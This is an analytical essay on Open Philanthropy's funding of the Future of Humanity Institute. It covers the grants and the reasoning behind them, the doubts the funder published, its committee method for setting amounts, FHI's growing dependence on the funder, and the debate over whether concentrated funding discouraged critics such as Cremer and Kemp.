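These rules are better suited to preventing favouritism than to correcting a shared mistake. A colleague who has never met a grantee may still have learned about AI risk from the same few writers. In August 2017, five months after announcing its first large grant to FHI, Open Philanthropy also stopped writing publicly about staff members' personal relationships with the organisations it funded, and revised the post on hits-based giving to match. This removed one way for outsiders to check its grant decisions.

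The comparison with malaria has a weakness too. Malaria researchers find out when they are wrong, because a treatment fails or a net does not keep mosquitoes out. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that people trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe get very little feedback of this kind. Someone can think about AI risk for ten years and know every argument without ever learning which of them are sound. Their views can still have value, but the lack of feedback is a reason to treat them more like a philosopher's views than a doctor's.

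Critics outside the community have objected to how few people set the agenda. Gebru (2022), a computer scientist, described the movement in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* as overwhelmingly white and male and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Gebru argued that its ideas were driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions about AI, and that safety research had to study society as well as the technology. Campos and Schiff cite them for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and add that only a minority of people at FHI and MIRI had a background in technical AI research.

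These critics were mostly writing about the influence the community had gained by the 2020s, not about how Open Philanthropy reasoned in 2016. A group's make-up also doesn't show that its arguments are wrong, but people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If Open Philanthropy had taken more of its early advice from people who study how governments and companies use technology, it might have given higher priority to harms that were already under way.

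Members of the community also disagreed with one another. In June 2014 Alexander Berger and Karnofsky disagreed in public about how promising the cause was, although they worked in the same office and talked to many of the same people. According to Campos and Schiff, Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano brought in a view quite different from MIRI's, that AI would improve more gradually and be less difficult to make safe. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen report that Open Philanthropy has funded people who disagree with it and with one another, and that it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. The contest took place years after the decision, so it is weak evidence of how open the funder was in 2016. Disagreement about how to solve a problem also doesn't show that anyone has looked closely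 at whether the problem exists.

### Ten advisers and one source

Suppose a donor thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false and asks ten advisers about it, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If they worked independently and all say the claim is true, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten are repeating what they read in the same book, which is also right 70% of the time, the donor should be only 70% confident, and asking another hundred readers of the book would not change that.

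Real advisers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* equally reliable advisers each estimate a number, and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent advisers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | What ten advisers are worth | The most that any number of advisers can be worth |
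|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody can measure the correlation among the opinions of Karnofsky's advisers, but even a moderate one would limit how much a funder could learn by consulting more people. At a correlation of 0.5, hiring everyone at FHI would give a funder the equivalent of no more than two independent opinions. Any careful reader might still find a mistake in the book's argument, but would be less likely to notice what the book left out.

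People also choose their communities. If 100 people hear the argument for AI risk and ten are convinced enough to work on the problem, a donor who consults those ten will find that they all agree, and may never meet the other 90. Shulman had warned GiveWell in 2013 that published estimates of existential risk have a similar problem, because people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

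Some of the evidence that seemed to come from outside was also connected to FHI. In Beckstead's 2014 interview, the institute's manager counted the "active involvement of Stuart Russell" among the results of its work to raise awareness of AI risk. He also said that FHI's members had advised and supported a new centre at MIT, evidently the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference. Karnofsky later treated Russell's agreement and the conference as reasons to believe that experts had no strong counterarguments.

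FHI was telling potential donors about its achievements, so it may have claimed too much credit. Russell was also able to reject a bad argument about his own field, and accepting one would have risked his reputation. His agreement is therefore good evidence that the argument could withstand an expert's scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that someone outside Bostrom's circle had reached the same conclusion independently.

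### The three explanations against the dates

In June 2014 Karnofsky already guessed that work on AI risk would be useful and hoped to make it a priority. This was a month before Bostrom's book was published and seven months before the Puerto Rico conference. GiveWell's post from that month calls Beckstead a former employee, so he was not yet on the staff. But Karnofsky had known Shulman since 2007 and had spent the past year meeting people who worked in AI. Together, these contacts seem to have started the change, because Shulman and others gave him the idea and his new acquaintances gave him reason to doubt that experts had refuted it.

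After that, how well each explanation fits depends on which question Karnofsky was trying to answer. The first was whether the risk was real, and by early 2015 his friends' accounts, the response to the book and the reports from the conference had persuaded him that it was. The case for the book's influence is strongest on this question, although he already leaned that way.

The book's success weakened the separate argument that the risk was neglected. After Musk's gift, Open Philanthropy (2015) was unsure whether the field had become crowded, and the research competition and Dewey's survey settled that question. FHI's circle was closely involved in both, but the main facts were easy to check.

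AI overtook biosecurity in Open Philanthropy's ranking of risks between March 2015 and May 2016, mainly because of the forecast. The friends who advised Karnofsky on the forecast based their reasoning on developments in machine learning, not on Bostrom's book. Concern for future generations, which Beckstead and Shulman both encouraged, may have made the stakes look larger. But GiveWell had heard Shulman's case in 2013 for ranking AI above other risks, and Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first in early 2015, so something else must have changed the order.

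It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same decision without *Superintelligence*, because the explanations overlap. Musk recommended the book five months before he paid for the research competition. If the book prompted his gift, without it there might have been no competition to show Open Philanthropy how many good proposals lacked money. Karnofsky's note of June 2014 makes it likely that Open Philanthropy would have funded some work on AI risk anyway. Whether it would have made AI a major priority by 2016 is much less certain.

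Some private records could narrow down the explanations. Staff at Open Philanthropy argued for grants in internal documents, which other staff then rewrote for the public, and the originals might show which reasons mattered when. Karnofsky's notes or emails from before July 2014 would be more useful. If his friends in AI had already told him that their colleagues had no answer to the case for AI risk, the book probably made less difference than he remembered. A test of the community's influence would compare how individual staff members ranked AI and biosecurity in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and which of them had ties to FHI. If those without ties moved AI up their rankings at the same time and by as much as the others, friendship would be a poor explanation.

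## What Open Philanthropy gave FHI and why

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in September 2016, four months after announcing that AI risk would be a major priority, but the money was for biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), the grant was for hiring Piers Millett to work on pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy considered it part of a larger grant that, for logistical reasons, came six months later.

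### The recorded grants

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who investigated it or set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Piers Millett | Nick Beckstead, as part of the next grant |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support, mainly for reserves and junior staff | Beckstead |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | Work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | Beckstead |
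| February 2020 | $939,263 | Positions for doctoral students | Committee |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | Committee |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers, over two years | Committee |
| August 2021 | $30,000 | Survey asking economists how likely global growth is to rise significantly | Not stated |
| August 2021 or later | $400,000 | Administration and operations | Not stated |
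| **Total** | **$20,439,235** | | |

Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey* gives the survey's date. Beckstead, who had once worked at FHI, investigated grants worth about 70% of the total, and the committee set the amounts of grants worth another 28%. Open Philanthropy filed only the 2017 grant, less than a tenth of the money, under AI risk, so a search of its records for AI grants to FHI will miss most of the AI work it funded there.

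The list also leaves out grants for FHI's work that went to other organisations. One, which Open Philanthropy recorded as a gift to Oxford University, was for research on the global politics of AI by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who moved from Yale to FHI. The largest was £1.5 million, which the charity Effective Ventures received in December 2022 for an office, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*.

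| Recipient | Date | Amount | Connection with FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | By October 2018 | $429,770 | Dafoe's research at FHI |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | May 2020 | $450,000 | Visiting researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI |
| Effective Ventures | December 2022 | $1,835,390 | Office space for FHI and several other organisations |
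| Yale University | 2017 | $299,320 | Dafoe's research, partly at FHI |
| University of Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism | By February 2022 | $776,271 | A new office for FHI and three other organisations |
| University of Oxford | October 2018 | $26,086 | Research costs of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had recently left FHI, and of an Oxford research group |

The first three grants in this table were mainly for FHI's people or premises, and adding them raises the total to about $23.2 million. Adding all six raises it to about $24.3 million. That overstates FHI's share, because other organisations also used both offices. The usual figure of $20.4 million is accurate for grants in FHI's name but somewhat low for what Open Philanthropy spent on FHI's work.

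### The case for the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy explained most fully why it funded FHI in March 2017, when it announced £1,620,452 in general support, which FHI could spend as it saw fit. FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. The reserves would then cover about sixteen months of spending instead of four. That would let FHI offer jobs without waiting for grant decisions and keep paying researchers between grants.

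Much of the case for the grant rested on Bostrom. Open Philanthropy reported Beckstead's view that *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. Beckstead thought a key benefit of the grant might be more work from Bostrom. But Open Philanthropy noted that Bostrom's work already had funding, and it did not explain how more money would increase his output. Larger reserves might have spared him some fundraising, which would help if fundraising was keeping him from writing.

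Beckstead was also impressed by the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's other researchers, and counted their effective altruist values in their favour. FHI was working with DeepMind on technical safety research, which gave it a connection to one of the leading AI developers. FHI could also use the money straight away, which mattered because Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in 2016 without knowing whether it would find large grants to make.

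Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus on strategic questions about AI and a comparable record of studying them. This is a good reason to fund FHI if the only alternative is to leave those questions alone, but a rich funder can also pay someone to start a new group. Open Philanthropy soon did this with its largest AI grant of 2018, which was to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, according to its review of that year. In early 2017 it had little choice if it wanted to support an experienced group. The lack of rivals is evidence that the field was small, but it isn't evidence that FHI would use more money well.

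### The doubts about FHI

Open Philanthropy published its reservations alongside its reasons:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from anyone like a principal investigator, the senior scientist who directs a research team. Open Philanthropy thought they might choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more guidance.
- Bostrom was responsible for a substantial part of FHI's most valuable work and gave junior staff relatively little guidance.
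- FHI had limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was also somewhat limited, which could make it less credible on those subjects or lead it to miss important points.

Together, the first two doubts led Open Philanthropy to suspect that the benefits of further funding might grow much more slowly than the funding itself. An invented model shows why. Suppose that Bostrom accounts for a share *b* of FHI's impact, that more money cannot increase his part, and that the funder multiplies spending on everyone else by *k*. If the new staff are as productive as the old ones, FHI's impact compared with before is

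new impact / old impact = *b* + (1 − *b*)*k*

| Bostrom's share of the impact | Impact if spending on everyone else doubles | Impact if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

The true figures would be lower if new recruits had even less supervision than existing staff. *Superintelligence* was therefore evidence that FHI had been worth funding in the past, but weaker evidence that the next £1 million would do as much good. Open Philanthropy saw this problem but did not blame Bostrom for how he divided his time, which it considered a deliberate and possibly reasonable choice.

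Open Philanthropy was more hopeful about FHI's technical skill, because some recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning and Millett would bring expertise in biosecurity. It also listed questions to ask later, including what new staff had produced, whether the reserves had been useful and how FHI's work with AI companies was going.

### What the 2018 figures mean

In October 2018, FHI announced that Open Philanthropy would give it up to £13.3 million, several times the size of the previous award and the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the donation "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

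The award was a package of smaller ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for three programmes:

- A new education and training programme, led by the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. This became the Research Scholars Programme, for people early in their careers.
- Biosecurity research, where FHI wanted to keep its staff and attract more.
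- The Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe had set up in 2017, partly with money from that year's general support.

The package also covered full scholarships for up to eight graduate students and work on macrostrategy, FHI's name for research on how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects.

Open Philanthropy capped its funding for FHI at £13,428,434 over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year for an institute whose annual income had recently been about £1 million. It committed £6 million at the start and made the rest conditional on FHI's success in hiring. It revised the amounts five times between November 2018 and January 2021, by which point it had committed $12,250,810.

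Those revisions explain why FHI's own figure is slightly different. According to Good Ventures, the ceiling was £13,328,434 in September 2019. Open Philanthropy later raised it by exactly £100,000, but Sandberg kept the original figure, rounded to £13.3 million, in FHI's final report. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also still lists an old figure for the commitment, $12,066,809, so a total based on it will be about $184,000 too low.

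The ceiling is in pounds and the commitment in dollars, so the two figures look closer than they are. At about $1.30 to the pound, roughly the rate in late 2018, the commitment was worth £9.4 million, or 70% of the ceiling. When Open Philanthropy last revised the amounts, it had not committed the remaining £4 million or so. Using the ceiling instead of the commitment would raise the total for all eight grants from $20.4 million to about $25.6 million.

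The amount FHI spent is a third figure, lower than the amount it could have received. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant remained unspent. Since he gives the grant as £13.3 million, the unspent part may include money that Open Philanthropy never committed.

### Whether the 2018 package answered the doubts

An award more than eight times the size of the last one needs explaining if Open Philanthropy expected the benefits to grow much more slowly than the money. The most likely explanation is that most of the new money was for work other than Bostrom's. Cotton-Barratt and Dafoe led two of the three largest programmes, so FHI could do more without much more of Bostrom's time. In terms of the model, Open Philanthropy was trying to increase the share of the impact that came from people other than Bostrom. This is an inference from the choice of programmes, because Open Philanthropy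 did not explain how the package related to its earlier doubts.

The package also partly addressed FHI's lack of policy experience. Dafoe studied the international politics of AI, and Open Philanthropy had funded that research since 2017, when he was still at Yale. Open Philanthropy therefore knew more about this programme than about the new one for research scholars.

Its response to the lack of supervision was more mixed. A training programme gave junior researchers a leader responsible for them, but it also brought in many more of them. After 2018, about 93% of the money granted in FHI's name was also for doctoral students, research scholars and other people early in their careers. Doctoral students have academic supervisors, but the scholars' supervision depended heavily on how much time Cotton-Barratt and other senior staff could give them.

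The package did least to address machine learning. FHI listed technical AI safety among the fields the money would support, but it was not one of the three largest parts. The biosecurity money could deepen FHI's technical knowledge of biosecurity if it attracted the right people. Open Philanthropy avoided funding empty posts by paying part of the money only after successful hiring. But FHI could meet that condition by recruiting people, without improving how it supervised them.

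### The short public case

Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2018 package is under 200 words. It states the purpose and terms of the funding, but does not explain why FHI was likely to use the money well or address the questions from 2017. The 2017 writeup was several times as long, though that grant was about a sixth of the size. The closest thing to a published reason is Beckstead's comment in FHI's announcement. He credited FHI with major contributions to the study of AI risk and other long-term issues, and hoped the money would expand this work and help talented people enter the field.

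The short announcement fits the funder's general approach. In its post on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists are well placed to support work whose importance only people with deep knowledge can see, which makes it hard to justify to a wide audience. Seven months before the award, in a talk recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2017), Karnofsky said he expected many such projects to "dramatically fail". The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, currently puts it more mildly: it expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

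FHI was a natural candidate for hits-based giving. It had already produced one large success, and a programme for young researchers can be worthwhile even if only a few of them do important work. Hits-based giving justifies accepting a high risk of failure, but it doesn't justify leaving the bet unexplained. If a grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, success must be worth ten times the grant's cost to break even, which for the 2018 commitment is more than $120 million. Open Philanthropy could have published a rough account of what such a success would look like and how likely it seemed. Without one, outsiders cannot later judge whether a failed grant had been a good bet.

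Open Philanthropy's better defence is that explanations take time to write. According to Coefficient Giving's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk in 2016, and other people also spent time on them. The posts still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. At $200 an hour, 70 hours would cost $14,000, or about 0.1% of the 2018 commitment. That figure understates the loss, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money and the same people could have been looking for other grants. Still, the time required is a much better reason to keep explanations short for small grants than for one of more than $12 million.

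Open Philanthropy's private reasoning may also have been more thorough than its short announcement shows. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) includes some of its internal guidance for programme officers, which covers reservations about a grant and predictions of how it will turn out. Beckstead may well have written several pages on both for the FHI award. But in September 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated its large grantees in the effective altruism community more deeply than it had.

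### How the committee set the amounts

Open Philanthropy gave that warning when describing its new way of setting grant sizes for these grantees. As they grew, it had found it hard to judge how much to give each one. It also thought it was not providing enough oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. From February 2020, a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the amounts of FHI's main grants, instead of Beckstead alone.

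Members read material from the organisations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged their allocations to get the final amounts. A member who wanted more for FHI therefore had to propose less for other organisations or for future giving. In 2017, by contrast, Beckstead had presented the case for FHI on its own.

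Averaging gives weight to strong minority opinions. If four of five members want to give an organisation nothing and the fifth wants to give it $5 million, a majority vote gives it nothing, but an average gives it $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. This suits hits-based giving because an unusual project may have only one enthusiastic supporter.

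The method also gives members an incentive to exaggerate. If four members propose $1 million and the fifth thinks $2 million is right, the fifth can get that result by proposing $6 million. Nobody has reported that members did this, and close colleagues may have been reluctant to. But they discussed the grantees before voting and could often have guessed one another's figures.

Other funders also combine many people's opinions. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, does this to rely less on any one person, according to Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes*. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, deliberately kept its committee small and limited it to people close to the organisation.

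Open Philanthropy gave no fuller public explanation for funding FHI once the committee was involved. When it awarded $3.1 million in 2021, it wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier writeups, and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. That announcement refers back to the May 2020 grant announcement, which refers back to the one from July 2018. The 2018 announcement gives no pros and cons, so the latest available were from March 2017, before FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme.

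Open Philanthropy used the same sentence when it gave $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it was standard wording. Read literally, it would imply that Open Philanthropy still had doubts about supervision and FHI's dependence on Bostrom in 2021, but it is weak evidence of what the committee thought of FHI. Open Philanthropy ended the experiment in February 2022 and replaced the committee with two grantmaking teams.

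## Whether the grants freed FHI or made it dependent

When Open Philanthropy replaced its committee in February 2022, it had been FHI's most important funder for about four years. Former FHI staff generally remember its money freeing them from chasing academic grants. Critics worried that a few donors had too much influence over what researchers in the field studied and what they dared to say. Both views can be right, because a donor who frees an institute from many small obligations may also be very hard to replace.

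### The case that the money freed FHI

For much of FHI's first decade, its staff had fitted their research to other people's grants, including the insurance project that Amlin paid for. After the awards of 2017 and 2018, Sandberg writes, they were "free to expand our research in ways we thought would make the most difference". Researchers could set up their own teams and run them largely as they liked. FHI grew from the equivalent of 12 full-time staff in 2013 to about 40 people just before the pandemic, when its research meetings were standing room only.

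Sandberg calls the money "unrestricted", but only about a tenth of the $20.4 million that Open Philanthropy granted in FHI's name was general support. Nearly all the rest was for particular programmes. Those programmes were still much broader than a study of insurance models, and at least one came from FHI's own experience of recruiting. Its staff often found job applicants too attached to narrow topics, so the Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to explore. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a page for applicants, a good grasp of macrostrategy helps people choose projects that matter more in the long term.

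The money did not give most people at FHI a secure job. FHI offered two- or three-year contracts so that it could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg guesses that only about 30% of them were offered an extension. Looking back, he thinks long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than large sums. By that standard the 2018 package was a clear improvement on Amlin's contract, but it ran for three years, no longer than FHI's founding grant.

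### What the grants paid for

| Part of FHI | Open Philanthropy's support | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme | Costs until 2021 from the 2018 package, then $1.6 million, then most or all of $3.1 million for early-career researchers | Two-year posts for young researchers |
| Doctoral scholarships | Up to eight students from the 2018 package, then $0.9 million | Students in fields from law and engineering to medicine and zoology |
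| Biosecurity | Piers Millett's post, then a large part of the 2018 package | Research on Covid-19 and laboratory accidents, and advice to governments |
| Governance of AI Program | Part of the 2017 grant and a large part of the 2018 package | FHI's largest team, which became independent in 2021 |

The Governance of AI Program is the best evidence that the grants made new work possible. It did not exist before 2017, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for it from the start. In 2018 Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance, and Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues later proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The team left Oxford in 2021 and still operates as the Centre for the Governance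 of AI, although FHI has closed.

The biosecurity team's work shows the value of having researchers on salary before a crisis. When the pandemic began, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. An academic grant for the same work would probably have taken months to win. FHI's Gregory Lewis and a co-author also listed dangerous human-caused exposures to pathogens between 1975 and 2016, many of them in laboratories.

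It is harder to credit the grants with the success of FHI's alumni. Ough reports that many now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government. Two research scholars helped Owain Evans create a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully, which major developers still use. Open Philanthropy paid for the scholars' programme, so it can claim some of the credit. Its claim is weaker for the best-known alumnus, Jan Leike, because his work helping to develop the now standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers dates from 2017, before the largest grants. People who win places in a competitive programme also tend to do well wherever they go, so a fairer measure would compare the scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

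### How much FHI relied on one funder

An institute depends on a funder if the funder supplies much of its income, nobody else could easily replace the money, and the funder's wishes affect what the institute studies. These conditions need separate tests because an institute can rely heavily on a funder for income without changing its research.

In early 2017 FHI's income was about £1 million a year. Open Philanthropy listed FHI's other funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individual donors. The European Research Council's €2 million award comes to about £350,000 a year if FHI spread it over five years, and the Future of Life Institute's $1.8 million comes to about £490,000 a year over three. At those rates the two grants account for most of the £1 million. But the Future of Life Institute made its awards in 2015, so that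 money was probably running out as the 2018 package began.

The package had a ceiling of almost £4.5 million a year. How large a share of FHI's income this represented depends on how much of it FHI received and on what happened to the other grants:

| Open Philanthropy's money per year | Share if other income is £1 million | Share if other income is £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £4.48 million (the full ceiling) | 82% | 90% |
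| £3.14 million (the sum it had committed by 2021) | 76% | 86% |
| £1.57 million (half the committed sum) | 61% | 76% |

The last row adjusts for the large part of the grant that FHI never spent. Even in that row, Open Philanthropy supplies well over half the money, and the table leaves out its separate grants of 2020 and 2021.

FHI had relied on one main source before. The Martin School had provided 60% of its regular funding up to 2016, with Amlin and private donors providing 20% each. Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated:

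effective number of funders = 1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 2.3

If Open Philanthropy later provided 76% of FHI's funding and four others provided 6% each, the effective number of funders is 1.7. The fall is probably larger than calculated, because the earlier shares exclude competitive research grants, but FHI still did not go from many funders to one.

Open Philanthropy's money was much harder to replace than the Martin School's because there was so much more of it. To raise £3.14 million a year from the European Research Council, FHI would have needed about nine grants like its €2 million one at the same time. Growth also removed most of the protection the 2017 grant had provided. With spending at £4.14 million a year, the enlarged reserves would last less than four months, about as long as the smaller ones would have lasted before the grant.

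Open Philanthropy seems to have foreseen some of this, since it planned to ask after the 2017 grant whether FHI had won other grants. Sandberg reports that many ordinary people also began to send FHI money, so the large grants did not put off every other donor, but these were small sums. Another large funder seemed to appear in the summer of 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was in the Bahamas planning to give away large sums to protect the long-term future. Ough found that FHI staff were among the people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas that summer. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in the autumn, and it turned out he had defrauded his customers.

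### Steering and prior agreement

FHI clearly depended on Open Philanthropy for income, but it is harder to tell whether the money changed its research, because the two organisations already agreed about so much. Open Philanthropy paid for biosecurity, AI governance and the training of young researchers, which were all its own priorities. Good Ventures describes the 2021 grant as part of an effort to increase the number of people studying humanity's long-run future. The list of grants would look the same whether FHI took up this work to please its funder or had wanted to do it anyway and the money made it possible.

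FHI was interested in biosecurity before it received the grant to hire Millett. Its staff had attended a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry in September 2014, two years earlier. But Open Philanthropy described expertise in biosecurity as a "key staffing need" at FHI and then funded a hire to supply it. Having views on whom FHI should hire gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the institute, even if FHI agreed with them.

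The evidence on AI governance is mixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled a race between AI projects in which a winner-takes-all prize tempts each team to neglect safety. But Open Philanthropy was concerned about the deliberate misuse of AI before it became a major subject at FHI. FHI held a workshop on malicious uses of AI in 2017, and Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy, was one of many co-authors of the report that followed. The idea could have reached FHI through Amodei's expertise rather than the grants. Sandberg also writes that FHI still concentrated on dangers that involve no human malice.

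Much of FHI's other work had little to do with Open Philanthropy's programmes. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the absence of visible aliens is less puzzling than it seems, because estimates of how often life arises are very uncertain. Others studied the moral status of digital minds, and Sandberg tried to work out the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. The range of this work suggests that Open Philanthropy was not pressing FHI's established researchers to stick to its own priorities.

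However, a funder can change an institute's research without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that two of an institute's ten researchers work on subjects the funder favours, and the funder pays for 20 more people to do the same. The share of staff working on those subjects rises from 20% to 73%, although nobody has given an order. This seems the most likely way that Open Philanthropy affected FHI's research, since the governance programme became the largest team.

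Several kinds of evidence would help to separate steering from agreement:

- Drafts of FHI's plans from before it discussed them with Open Philanthropy. Programmes that already appear there were not the funder's idea.
- Proposals that Open Philanthropy rejected or asked FHI to rewrite.
- Cases in which the two organisations disagreed about a subject's importance, and what FHI did next.
- A comparison with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had similar interests. If AI governance rose from 10% to 35% of FHI's papers while it rose from 10% to 25% of Cambridge's, only 10 of FHI's 25 points would need a local explanation. The grants would be one candidate and Dafoe's arrival another.

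### FHI's influence on its funder

FHI had begun to influence Open Philanthropy before the grants. In his 2016 forecast, Karnofsky considered the survey of AI scientists that Bostrom had helped to run. FHI had been asking experts for such predictions since 2011. In the late 1990s Bostrom had also estimated that computers would have enough power for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. Open Philanthropy returned to the question behind that estimate, how much computing power would match a human brain, in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, formerly of FHI.

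The 2021 survey of economists bore more directly on the funder's belief that transformative AI may be near, because it covered the chance of much faster economic growth. A funder that gets evidence for its priorities from an institute it supports has some reason to worry that the evidence will favor what it already believes. The risk was modest here because the economists gave the forecasts, but survey writers still choose the wording and the respondents.

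In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, write that Karnofsky's "most important century" essays strongly echo the outlook of Bostrom's early papers. Karnofsky had questioned two premises of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* in 2014, so he may have moved towards Bostrom's position. However, the resemblance does not show where he got his later views.

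### The fear of offending funders

Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines three beliefs: that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Under this approach, a fair, sustainable civilisation that lasts a billion years without major technical progress counts as a catastrophe, as does extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would accept this, and argue that a field that affects everyone should not rest on the values of a small and powerful minority.

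To measure the approach's dominance, they counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, combined, and 24 for a 2018 paper with an alternative framework. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Adjusting for age, Bostrom's papers had about 39 citations a year each and the newer paper about 8, which narrows the gap from about forty to one to about five to one. Bostrom's definitions had also shaped the field long before Open Philanthropy funded FHI, so concentrated funding did not make the approach dominant, though it may have helped to keep it dominant.

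Cremer and Kemp put Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $14 million, which matches the awards of 2017 and 2018 alone. The money became central to the dispute after Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Cremer wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that the published version was the 28th. By Cremer's account, some reviewers insisted that the community welcomed criticism and then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars warned privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but Cremer argued that a field in which people feel it is "neither free nor fair".

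Several funders replied within days. William MacAskill apologised for the experience and offered to help fund critical work. Another funder promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted its anger did not speak for it, and that discouraging critical work could do substantial harm.

These assurances are worth something, because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing. But they can't settle the question, since rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason and people can censor themselves even if no funder punishes anyone. One commenter in the same discussion stayed anonymous, saying that open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or a grant. Cremer's affiliation with FHI shows that a researcher there could publish a sharp attack on its founding ideas, but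 not how many others decided against trying.

Other commenters defended funders' right to be selective. One, who used the name Rubi, thought the paper was poorly argued and said that consistently bad work should eventually lose its funding, but did not think this paper came close to justifying that. Another commenter pointed out that people find it hard to judge a paper's quality separately from whether they agree with its conclusion. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, not to refute the approach, and that critics were holding their paper to a higher standard than orthodox ones.

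Cremer wanted to break up large funding bodies and reduce each organisation's reliance on any one source. Suppose a researcher has a £200,000 grant from one funder and sees a 5% chance that publishing a critical paper will end it. The expected loss is £10,000. If five funders give £40,000 each and each independently has a 5% chance of withdrawing, the expected loss is still £10,000, but the chance of losing everything falls from 5% to about one in three million. That would make speaking out much less frightening. The benefit disappears if all five funders take offence at the same things, and one commenter objected that funders who agree too closely are no better than a single one. Another asked how anyone could break up a private foundation, which is a fair question because its owners would have to choose to do it.

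Cremer and Kemp continued to work in the field after publishing this criticism. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer repeated the criticism for a wider audience and described existential risk research as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". The two republished their paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

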